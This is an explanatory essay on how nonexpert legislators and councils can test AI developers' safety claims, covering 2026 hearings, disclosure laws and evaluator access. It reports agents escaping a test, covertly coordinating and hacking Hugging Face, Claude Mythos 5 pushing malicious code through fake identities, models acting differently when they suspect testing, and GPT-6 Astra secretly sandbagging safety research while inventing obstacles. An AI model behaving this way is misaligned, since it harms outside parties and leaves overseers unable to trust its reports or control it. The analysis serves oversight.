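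| Does it say how likely and how severe a harm it would accept? | No company scored above 10% | She could see whether there is a figure, but not whether it is sensible |
| Do its testers try as hard as a real attacker to draw out dangerous abilities? | OpenAI scored 90%, but five companies scored 0% | Probably not |
| Has it shown that its safeguards would keep risk below the level it accepts? | No company scored above 50% | No |

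A layperson could also find many of the changes the researchers noticed between versions. In August 2025, xAI replaced "would" with "may" in several commitments and dropped a promise to have outsiders test its safeguards. Google DeepMind's earlier framework named three internal councils that might review its decisions, but the next version referred only to an "appropriate governance function". Software that compares two documents would show these changes in seconds. But a company may have good reasons for a change, and Stelling and colleagues found it hard to tell improvement from retreat when companies didn't explain their changes.

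Technical detail may mislead a layperson who tries to apply the harder criteria. Amazon scored highest for protecting its models from theft, at 74%, partly because it described its security over nearly three pages and named specific encryption standards. A council member can see that this is more detailed than a sentence about "appropriate" security, but she can't tell whether the measures would stop a determined thief. She might even find the description more impressive because she can't follow it, as the mock jurors in the PCB trial did with the eminent expert's testimony.

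### A four-part check

A committee could use a much shorter list for spoken answers, with four questions:

1. What did we ask?
2. What did the witness say?
3. What evidence did the witness offer?
4. What is missing?

Suppose the developer in the hospital example is testifying again. A council member asks, "Did you test the model on hospital networks with its safeguards off, and what happened?" The witness replies, "Protecting hospitals is one of our highest priorities. We ran the most extensive tests in our history before release and brought in outside security specialists. The model refused every attack on a hospital network, and you can read about our approach in the system card."

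The reply is fluent and on topic, and it includes a result. While the witness speaks, a council staff member fills in a form.

| Part of the check | Staff member's notes |
|---|---|
| What did we ask? | Whether the company tested the model on hospital networks with the safeguards off, and the result |
| What did the witness say? | There were many tests before release, outsiders took part, and the model refused every attack |
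| What evidence did the witness offer? | The system card, but no page number, number of attempts or names of outside specialists |
| What is missing? | Whether the safeguards were on or off in those tests, and any result with them off |

Based on the last row, the council member can next ask, "Were the safeguards on when the model refused?" If the witness says yes, she can ask whether anyone ran the same tests with the safeguards off. If he says he doesn't know, she can ask for a written answer by a specific date. The lawyer in the *Bronston* case needed to ask a similar follow-up question.

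The check shouldn't make the council suspicious of every witness. If this witness had said, "Yes, and it completed twelve break-ins. The details are on page 112," the staff member could have left the last row empty. But every answer leaves something out, so a hostile member could always find something to put in that row. The staff should therefore list only missing information that the member asked for or that could change the council's conclusion.

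No experiment has tested this check as a whole. The first part serves much the same purpose as the text on Rogers and Norton's screen, so there is some reason to think it would help. The third and fourth parts are harder for the staff, who must notice that "the system card" isn't precise evidence and that the witness never mentioned the safeguards.

They could notice this because the council member had asked about the safeguards. If she had asked only whether the model was safe for hospitals, the same reply might have seemed complete. Specialists could give committees a standard set of questions for each kind of risk, as Stelling and colleagues did for frameworks.

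Even with good questions, a checklist can reveal missing information but not false information. Suppose the witness had said, "Yes, we made forty attempts with the safeguards off, and the model refused them all. The results are on page 112." If page 112 repeated the claim, the checklist would show a precise answer with evidence and nothing missing, even though the model had completed twelve break-ins. The checklist would also pass a true answer about a poor test, such as one where the testers gave up after ten minutes.

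Developers can also learn what to write for each item on a checklist. Scores for safety frameworks have the same problem, because Stelling and colleagues assessed whether companies described a process, not how good it was. A company could score well on outside audits, for example, and then hire auditors who lacked the necessary expertise. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had helped the Emirati company G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%. The help may have improved G42's plans or shown the company what scorers look for, and we can't tell which from the score. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies outside the leading group may face less pressure to keep their promises, which makes it easier to publish ambitious ones.

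To discourage empty or false answers, a committee could pick a few of the most complete answers at random after each hearing and ask for the original test records behind them. Developers wouldn't know which answers the committee would pick, so they would have a reason to make them all accurate, provided that the committee could get the records and find someone able to read them.

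## What happened when elected bodies questioned AI developers in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. The agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons science committee to Britain's AI minister. Over the next few months, a group of US House Democrats, the New York City Council and another House of Commons committee questioned AI developers about the dangers of their systems.

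### Twenty-three questions from the minority

Rep. Greg Casar and other House Democrats sent three letters on 10 August. In one, they asked Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, for public hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would answer questions under oath. They also wanted the public to hear from independent experts. The other two letters, to OpenAI and Anthropic, contained 23 numbered questions and set a deadline of 24 August (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want AI CEOs under oath*).

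One question was whether an OpenAI model had left instructions to help the next model escape its constraints. This is a good question for a nonexpert to ask because anyone can see whether the company answered yes or no. But the members could not have checked a "no" without OpenAI's unreleased logs. The numbering of the questions also helps, since a reader can count the ones a company skipped.

It is unclear whether either company replied. The companies were free to ignore the letters, because members of the minority party can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena. As Stanciuc explains, Johnson and the Republican committee chairs decided whether to schedule hearings. Johnson had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in June and afterwards described a "light touch" approach to regulation.

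Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister about the Hugging Face incident. She gave him two weeks to reply and told him that she intended to publish both letters. Publishing them would let anyone check whether he had answered her questions, which outsiders can't do when a company replies privately.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Their committee chairs will then be able to hold the hearings Casar asked for and subpoena executives and documents. That will make it easier to get answers, but it won't help Democrats judge them. An oath may deter executives from lying, but not from giving a misleading answer that is literally true, as Bronston did.

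### "Flippant at best"

The New York City Council used its subpoena power for its hearing on 5 October. All 51 members sat as one committee for the first time since 2022. They were considering ten bills on AI, including proposals to make companies disclose information about their AI tools and to require outside approval for AI systems in the city.

*At NYC's AI hearing, ex-lab insiders warn humanity may lose control* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent policy staff to a New York City Council hearing on AI. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI did not attend despite a subpoena, and the council's Speaker, Julie Menin, plans to go to court over its absence. The council also heard from three former researchers at the companies.

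Menin asked each company to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario", and none gave a number. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know and didn't think it mattered whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable." She added that companies should not train a model unless they could make an extremely strong case that they could keep it under human control. Menin called this "flippant at best". Izaguirre reports that Dwyer then repeated that the percentage didn't matter and said OpenAI's commitment to safety did.

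There is a good case that Menin wrongly flagged an honest answer. Nobody has a record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, and even the companies' critics disagree about the odds. At the same hearing, Jacob Coxon, who had recently resigned from Anthropic, said that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI on the current path. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". If Dwyer had said 3%, the council would have had a precise figure based on little evidence.

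Dwyer told the council that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was unacceptable, which is also a reasonable point. If 1% is too high, the council doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 1% or 20% before it decides that companies must reduce it. Her answer may even have gone further than OpenAI's written policy, since Stelling and colleagues found that safety frameworks contain little about how much risk the companies would accept. A council could ask OpenAI to put the 1% limit in writing.

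However, some of the council's decisions do depend on the size of the risk. A rule that halves the risk removes ten percentage points if the risk is 20%, but only half a point if it is 1%. A council deciding how much cost to impose on companies would want at least a rough estimate. Dwyer also didn't say whether OpenAI had tried to estimate the risk, what range its researchers would give, or what evidence would narrow that range. The hospital witness's admission of ignorance was useful because it included details like these.

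Dwyer's second reply is harder to defend. Menin had asked how large the risk was, and Dwyer evaded the question by talking about her company's commitment. Her earlier "I don't know" was probably honest, though too brief. Menin reacted before she heard the evasion, so her objection may have been partly a false alarm.

The reporting makes this harder to judge. KPRC AM 950's *AI Leaders Struggle To Address Safety Risks* (2026), a short article the radio station produced with AI help, says Menin called the answer flippant because the executive couldn't give a number. It leaves out Dwyer's claim that the number didn't matter, which may have been what annoyed Menin. People who read only this article would probably think Menin had attacked a witness for admitting ignorance.

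KPRC also reports that the companies could not guarantee that their systems would always follow their safeguards. A guarantee would have been a worse answer, because no amount of testing could support it.

Menin's question was harder to answer well because it did not specify what counts as a catastrophe, what period she meant, or whether she was asking about one company's models or everyone's. She might have learned more by asking, "Has your company estimated the chance that it will lose control of one of its own models in the next five years? If so, who made the estimate, and what was it?" A company can answer yes or no to the first part, so "it doesn't matter" would clearly not answer it.

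Under Dwyer's standard, OpenAI should train only models that it can make an extremely strong case for controlling. A council member could also have asked to see that case for the model OpenAI was training at the time. This would have been a fair question, since OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test three months earlier.

### What the former employees knew

Menin had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, and Coxon appeared at her request, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Turner and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, testified under subpoena. Their evidence included what they had seen at work, interpretations of public information, and forecasts, which council members could not weigh equally.

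Former employees are most useful when they describe what outsiders could not have seen. Coxon, who had left Anthropic only the month before, said that AI now writes most of the code at the companies and that people no longer check it very carefully. A council could ask each company what share of its AI-written code a person reviews before anyone uses it, and how that share has changed over the past year.

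*It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Turner described trying to change a contract between Google and the Pentagon. He said he had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. The chief executive passed them to two senior policy executives, Allan Dafoe and Owen Larter, who, Turner said, "never finished evaluating it" before Google signed. This was only Turner's account, but he had named people who could confirm or deny it, and one of them, Larter, testified for Google DeepMind in London eight days later.

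Kokotajlo's most useful point drew on OpenAI's own disclosure. He said the agents that broke into Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores on their alignment evaluations", which are tests of whether a model behaves as its makers intend. The agents still coordinated in secret, and OpenAI took days to find out. Kokotajlo had left the company in 2024, so he spoke about the incident as an outside expert rather than an eyewitness. But he explained to the council why it mattered for its questions. If a developer says its models are safe because they do well on such tests, a council member can now ask how those tests differ from the ones the Hugging Face agents did well on.

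The forecasts are the hardest part of this evidence to use. Coxon and Turner's experience inside the companies doesn't show that they can predict what AI will do, and their figures differ. Council members also can't easily check such forecasts later, for the same reason they can't check a developer's estimate of a very rare disaster.

Kokotajlo gave a US Senate subcommittee a more checkable forecast five days before the New York hearing. He estimated about a 50% chance that companies would train AI to do the whole process of AI research by the end of 2028 (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). Legislators will be able to see whether this has happened, but they will learn little about how well he forecasts, because a single 50% forecast can't be badly wrong either way. They would need more of his predictions to judge that.

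He also testified in London on 13 October, so three legislative bodies heard him in two weeks. Because the same person gave the warning each time, repeating it added no evidence, though a city council might be impressed that the Senate and the House of Commons had also received it.

Former employees' accounts can also help overseers spot discrepancies. Kokotajlo told the Senate that about a thousand agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but Onwurah's letter refers to "several". Both could be true if only a few of the agents escaped or did the hacking. A legislator needs no technical training to ask OpenAI how many agents took part and what each group did.

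### Three panels in London

The House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has eleven members from three parties. On 22 September it invited OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to give evidence three weeks later. Its announcement, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026), listed some possible questions, including whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent safety tests, whether they would accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, and how to stop competition from lowering safety standards.

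MPs also had a House of Commons Library briefing, *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), published the day before the session. It introduces the main risks and ways of governing AI, and explains that people disagree about what the risks are and how likely they are. This general introduction would help a member follow the discussion, but would not help much in judging one company's test results.

The order of witnesses may have been more useful. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), the session went like this:

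| Start | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| 2 pm | Kokotajlo; Steven Adler, another former OpenAI researcher; the AI researcher Aengus Lynch; and Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at an organisation called Resolution |
| 3 pm | Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta |
| 4 pm | The director of the government's AI Security Institute and two senior civil servants |

Kokotajlo told MPs that the industry's tolerance of risk was "catastrophically high". He said that when he worked at OpenAI, he had felt pressure to "mince my words a bit" in public, and that the company had stopped some internal research and forecasts from being published. Adler described resistance inside OpenAI to calling the technology dangerous. Koopman (2026), in *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*, adds that Adler, who left in late 2024, acknowledged that the culture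 might have changed since. Because this concession weakened his own case, it is a reason to take the rest of what he said more seriously.

If OpenAI did stop researchers from publishing forecasts, its published documents may leave out things an overseer would want to know. A layperson could not have learned this by reading them. However, the allegation is about a period at least two years before the hearing, and a company may have good reasons not to publish some research, such as the risk of helping attackers.

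The committee put the former employees' evidence to the companies straight away. MPs could then easily check the answers by listing each allegation and seeing whether anyone responded to it. But the former employees had no chance to reply after the companies spoke, and Michael's debate judges often made the mistake of deciding before hearing such a reply. The committee could have asked the former employees to comment in writing on the companies' answers.

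The AI Security Institute spoke after the companies, so it could have corrected any mistakes they made about tests it had run. But the institute depends on developers' voluntary cooperation, which may give it a reason not to embarrass them in public.

Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said in a committee statement the next day that MPs had heard "disarray among the tech giants over the rules needed to keep us safe" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). The statement doesn't quote any of the companies' answers. Disagreement about the rules would not make those answers inadequate, because the committee had asked for opinions on policy, and four rivals might honestly hold different ones. Disagreement is even useful to MPs, since it suggests that the companies had not agreed on a common line beforehand.

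### Policy staff and technical questions

All four company witnesses in London worked on policy. Those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had "policy" in their job titles, and Gioino describes Google DeepMind's Larter as a senior policy executive. None had a title suggesting that they tested models or built safeguards.

The companies could say they sent the right people. The committee's announced questions were about whether tests should be mandatory and who should report incidents. A head of policy can say what law the company wants and commit the company to a position, which an engineer usually can't.

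But the same witness can't easily say how many attempts the testers made, or whether they tested a model with its safeguards off, because he probably knows the results only from colleagues or the system card. If someone left a result out of his briefing, he may give an incomplete answer without realizing it. When asked a follow-up question, he may only be able to reply, "I'll have to check."

Sending policy staff instead of researchers may also distort the comparison between the companies and their critics. In London, researchers spoke for an hour about how the technology might go wrong, and then policy staff defended the companies. The critics could discuss technical matters more easily, whether or not they were right. An MP could conclude that the companies had no good reply when the person who knew the reply had not attended.

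A committee that wants technical answers could invite the head of a specific testing team as well as a policy executive, and send them both the questions in advance. If the company refuses to send the team's head, the committee can set a deadline for written answers and ask who wrote them. It would also need more time than in London, where four companies had around 15 minutes each, including questions.

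### What the committee concluded

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November, five weeks after the session. The report identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety. One is the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Others include the lack of legal powers to access models, no mandatory incident reporting, and weak protection for whistleblowers.

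In its report, the committee praises the AI Security Institute's testing but points out that the institute is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that the institute will see a new model before release or hear about incidents, or that anyone will act when its assessment of a model differs from the company's. Among other measures, the committee wants laws to deal with known risks and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

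MPs could reach this conclusion about verification without technical training, because it concerns who has the power to check a claim, not whether the claim is true. The conclusion is probably correct, since a company that cooperates voluntarily can stop. But it isn't good evidence that the committee detected poor answers on 13 October. Byrne was already promising to propose new rules the day after the session, and the gaps would have existed even if every company witness had answered perfectly.

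On 30 November, Byrne asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, about companies using AI to improve AI. Burnham quoted a letter he had received the day before from the AI Security Institute, which also warned about this. Byrne (2026) writes in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that his committee's report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted that day. The report and the letter agreed on the danger, and the report may have influenced Burnham, but the letter may have mattered more.

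### A report with most of its evidence removed

Byrne had also been writing to Anthropic. On 5 November, the independent evaluator METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that most of the speed-up came from using AI in research and development.

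Anthropic let METR see internal data and documents but could remove any non-public information from METR's published report. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed, as far as it could, the important evidence it could not discuss.

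Byrne asked Anthropic for the full report and the reasons for the redactions. White (2026) refused to provide the full report on the company's behalf in a letter of 4 December, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. White wrote that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other AI developers, but conceded that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work".

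Anthropic refused to answer, but its refusal was unusually clear because it explained what it was withholding, why, and the downside of withholding it. Byrne still found a weakness in the explanation. He pointed out the same day, in *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), that a reason not to publish something isn't necessarily a reason to keep it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. Anthropic could reply that committees sometimes leak, but it would then have to defend that claim.

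Byrne also wrote that the refusal reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. This doesn't follow as easily, because a company worried about the pace of AI development might also want to keep its rivals from learning how to go faster. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motive.

If the committee does get the report, it will need help understanding it. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about what it meant.

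### Who noticed the inadequate answers

These three cases can't show how often nonexpert overseers detect inadequate answers, because nobody knows which answers were inadequate. We also can't know what New York's council members would have noticed without the former researchers, because no similar council heard the companies alone. News reports favour dramatic exchanges and may leave out good answers. But the cases do show some of the ways problems came to light.

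| Answer | Kind | How the problem came to light |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceXAI did not attend in New York | Refusal | It was obvious to everyone |
| OpenAI did not know the chance of catastrophe | Honest ignorance, with too little explanation | Menin objected at once, perhaps too harshly |
| OpenAI said that its commitment mattered, not the percentage | Answer to a different question | Anyone could compare it with Menin's question |
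| Companies told the council that they were focused on safety | General assurance that may have left out material facts | Former employees described poorly checked code and the days OpenAI took to notice the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic would not supply the full METR report | Refusal with a reason | METR disclosed the redactions, and Byrne questioned the reason |

The questioners noticed refusals and evasions with little or no technical help, but they needed former employees or specialists to tell them about facts that the companies had not mentioned. The reports of the hearings give no sign that anyone caught a company witness in a false statement, perhaps because no witness made one or because nobody in the room could tell.

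Some information came out too late for council members to ask about it at the New York hearing. On 9 October, four days after the hearing, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic's witness may not have known the details at the hearing either. The MPs in London had time to read the disclosure, and their November report mentions AI agents gaining access to government systems as one of the incidents that have damaged trust in AI.

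## Whether overseers have enough information to test an answer

If all 51 members of the New York City Council had been AI researchers, they would have asked better questions in October 2026, but they still couldn't have checked most of the answers without the companies' test records. People who want to help overseers therefore disagree about whether to give them more expertise or more information.

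To expose an omission, an overseer usually needs both a record that reveals it and the ability to notice the problem. If a council has a 10% chance of holding such a record, and a 30% chance of noticing the problem when it does, it will catch 3% of omissions.

| | Has the record 10% of the time | Always has the record |
|---|---|---|
| Members alone, who notice 30% | 3% | 30% |
| Members with technical staff, who notice 90% | 9% | 90% |

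With these invented numbers, records help more than staff do, and having both helps far more than having either alone. A council that already had the records would gain more from hiring staff. Staff also help a council get records, because they know which ones to ask for.

### How a civil trial compares

Courts have had to deal with the same problem, because parties to a civil lawsuit know little about each other's business at the start. The table compares a case in an American federal court with a typical legislative hearing.

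| | Federal civil case | AI developer at a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Each side must hand over relevant documents that the other requests | The developer usually chooses what to provide |
| Oath | Witnesses testify under oath, at trial and in interviews beforehand | Sometimes |
| Opponent | Has the same documents and can hire experts to read them | Critics often have only what the company has published |
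| Time | Months or years, with up to seven hours to question a witness before trial | About 15 minutes for each company in London |
| Science | Sometimes settled | Often unsettled, with test methods still changing |

The oath probably matters least, since it didn't stop Bronston from misleading his questioner. The documents matter more. An expert whom a party hires for the case must also disclose the data he considered, his fee and the cases in which he has recently testified. The court's rules therefore supply some of the indirect evidence that Goldman thought jurors would lack.

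Another rule addresses the problem of policy staff who can't answer technical questions. A party to a lawsuit can name the subjects it wants to ask a company about, and the company must send a witness and brief them on what it knows. If the witness hasn't asked colleagues about the tests, the judge could penalize the company. A committee could adopt a similar rule for developers.

People with access to documents may not use them well. In the asbestos trial, for example, the defence never called an expert to fill the gap in the other side's testimony.

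Courts also can't order a company to hand over knowledge that nobody has. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of California's governor, describes the scientific foundations of AI as immature and points to the lack of a rigorous science of testing. Bengio and colleagues call the result an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators who act early may lock in rules that don't work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. But a legislature can pass a law that makes companies produce more evidence, whereas a jury has to decide on the evidence it receives.

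### What the law now requires

California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws. California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about serious safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. They must also send that office a summary, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

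New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar requirements but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce those rules a year later. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way for developers to comply.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
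|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives what | The public gets frameworks and model reports; the Office of Emergency Services gets incident reports and internal-risk summaries | The public gets frameworks; the state gets incident reports | The Commission's AI Office gets full frameworks, model reports and incident reports; the public may get summaries |
| What developers may leave out of public versions | Trade secrets and details that would harm security | Much the same | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
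| Who can demand more | The attorney general, by investigating | The attorney general and a new state office | The AI Office, which can request documents and test models itself |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

It is unclear whether any authority has enforced these rules against a developer. None of the rules gives an individual legislator or a city council the right to see the records behind an answer. California's Office of Emergency Services is allowed, but not required, to pass incident reports to the state legislature, and the public can't obtain them under the state's open-records law.

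SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A misleading answer that is literally true, like Bronston's, is not perjury, but it might break this law. A council member who suspected a witness of misleading her could refer the answer to California's attorney general, who can investigate. However, the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. It also defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, so it might not cover a misleading answer about break-ins at one hospital.

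The same law protects some whistleblowers from retaliation. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, if they report a danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. These provisions don't cover an engineer in another department or a report made to a city council.

Developers also have a lot of freedom to choose what they report. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that neither SB 53 nor the European code specifies what a company must reveal about its internal use of models. The code asks for "a description of how the model has been used", which a company could satisfy with a page or a paragraph. Charnock and colleagues propose more specific questions. A legislator with no technical training could ask a witness several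 of them, such as what share of changes to the company's training process a human expert reviews, and whether its models usually work for minutes, hours or days without human direction.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Some developers now let outsiders see more than the law requires. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees'. It compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

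OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Comparing these arrangements to bank examination makes them look stronger than they are. A bank examiner works for a regulator, and the bank can't ask her to leave. METR has access because Anthropic agreed to provide it, which gives METR a reason to avoid a quarrel. The AI Security Institute also has a reason to avoid one. An agreed scope can also hide a problem. If an evaluator has agreed to examine only how a company monitors its models, a legislator can't use a clean report to judge the company's biological tests. Readers of such a report should first ask what the evaluator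 wanted to examine but couldn't.

Anyone can understand the main conclusion of METR's November report on the pace of Anthropic's research. But because of Anthropic's redactions, a legislator could not have learned much about why METR believed it, and would have had to decide how much to trust METR.

### Why developers withhold information

Developers have good reasons to keep some safety information private. A detailed account of a model's safeguards would help people trying to bypass them. Charnock and colleagues add that a model with unintended goals could use the same information to evade its developer's checks. Developers also want to protect their methods from competitors. If a company revealed that it had moved a large share of its computing power to automated research, its rivals might feel they had to do the same.

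Charnock and colleagues reply that companies can publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or evaluators in confidence. Civil courts can similarly let a party's lawyers and experts read the other side's trade secrets but forbid them to use the information elsewhere. OTA's staff saw classified work on missile defence and wrote about the subject without publishing secrets.

There is some evidence that confidential access works for AI too. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks trying to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new weaknesses. British and American government testers found ways past unpublished safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the companies used these findings to strengthen the safeguards. The companies did not have to publish their methods for any of this testing.

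Charnock and colleagues concede that confidential review doesn't protect a company's reputation with the reviewers, but that is a poor reason to avoid it, because an overseer wants someone to find the embarrassing facts.

A more serious difficulty is that readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or something embarrassing. SB 53 makes developers describe what kind of information they have removed from a published document and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. They must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can check it later. A committee could go further by asking a retired judge with security clearance, helped by a technical adviser, to read the redacted passages and decide which ones the company has good reason to withhold. Judges often settle court disputes over secret documents by reading them privately.

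### Two accounts of the same attack

Overseers can also learn from comparing two accounts of the same event, and in autumn 2026 they had an unusually good pair. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 instead tried to insert malicious code into a real software project unrelated to the test. It also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

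UK AISI published its first account, *Incident Report*, a week after discovering the attack. On 23 October it published a longer investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) the same day.

A layperson could start with the numbers. In August, AISI reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's figure was 9 of 43. These look inconsistent, but AISI counted runs by seven models and Anthropic counted only its own. The August report gives enough detail to work out the rest:

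| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The accounts agree but give different impressions. AISI wrote that the "overwhelming majority" of runs went as intended, which is true of the 122 runs taken together. Anthropic's figure shows more clearly that its model misbehaved about one time in five.

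Next, she could look at whom each side blames. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet, and Anthropic had made the model, so each had a reason to emphasise the other's part. AISI admitted that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. Its staff had worded some of the instructions wrongly, which led the agent to treat the task as unsolvable within the rules, and nobody had set up live monitoring. But the model also went beyond its task in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

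Anthropic's first public statement, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), was about the need for a wider conversation on how to test such agents safely. By the end of August, the company also blamed its models' willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In October it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Both organisations admitted things that made them look worse, which is a reason to believe those parts of their accounts.

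They agreed less about whether Anthropic had fixed the problem. Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where an agent could attack someone outside its task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs. Its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and another newer Anthropic model, Opus 5.5, never did. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the two organisations disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues think there isn't enough evidence to tell. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that its behaviour might be under test, while the newer models did so much more often.

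A witness from Anthropic might tell a committee, "Our newer models almost never do this." The answer would be accurate, and an MP who had read only the test results might accept it. An MP who had also read AISI's investigation could ask how often the newer models identified a situation as a possible test, and whether they behaved differently when they didn't.

The investigation also gives her a reason to treat a developer's report that its model correctly answers questions about harm as little evidence of what the model will do. The researchers reran the attack in a simulation and added up to 16 statements to Mythos 5's notes, indicating that the software's maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. When the researchers asked it separately, the model more often said that an attack would harm a real person if its notes contained more of these statements. It still continued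 the attack in every run with all 16. Even when the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Parts of AISI's technical report are easy to read because many of its charts have plain sentences as titles. But a legislator would struggle with phrases like "compaction summary" (the notes a model keeps of its earlier work). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) is a shorter version for general readers and would be a better place to start.

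The two accounts are not fully independent. Researchers from AISI and Anthropic worked closely together, shared their findings and studied the same records, so they could have made the same mistakes. Still, AISI had run the test and held the original records, so it could learn what had happened without relying on Anthropic. AISI has agreed to give the records to METR for a separate review.

AISI had to rely on Anthropic to learn why the model behaved as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task, but they call their evidence "relatively indirect" because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. AISI's researchers are experts, so their difficulty is good evidence that expertise alone isn't enough.

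### When the developer does not know

Anthropic learned of another incident partly because it was preparing to show its records to outsiders. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 records of its models' work, it disclosed three cases in which the models had broken into real computer systems during tests. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a fourth case, from January, in records that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). If a legislator had asked in early August how many incidents there were, Anthropic could have honestly answered three and been wrong.

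OpenAI described a case that is harder to detect in its November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had seen the company's model GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles when they gave it certain safety research to do. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, describing the work either as safety research or as research to make AI more capable. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it wasn't, and it didn't disclose that it was doing worse work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no gap.

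The drop was associated with ethical doubts the model expressed about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks the model would arguably have been right to refuse many of them openly. OpenAI's monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and the company has not found the exact cause.

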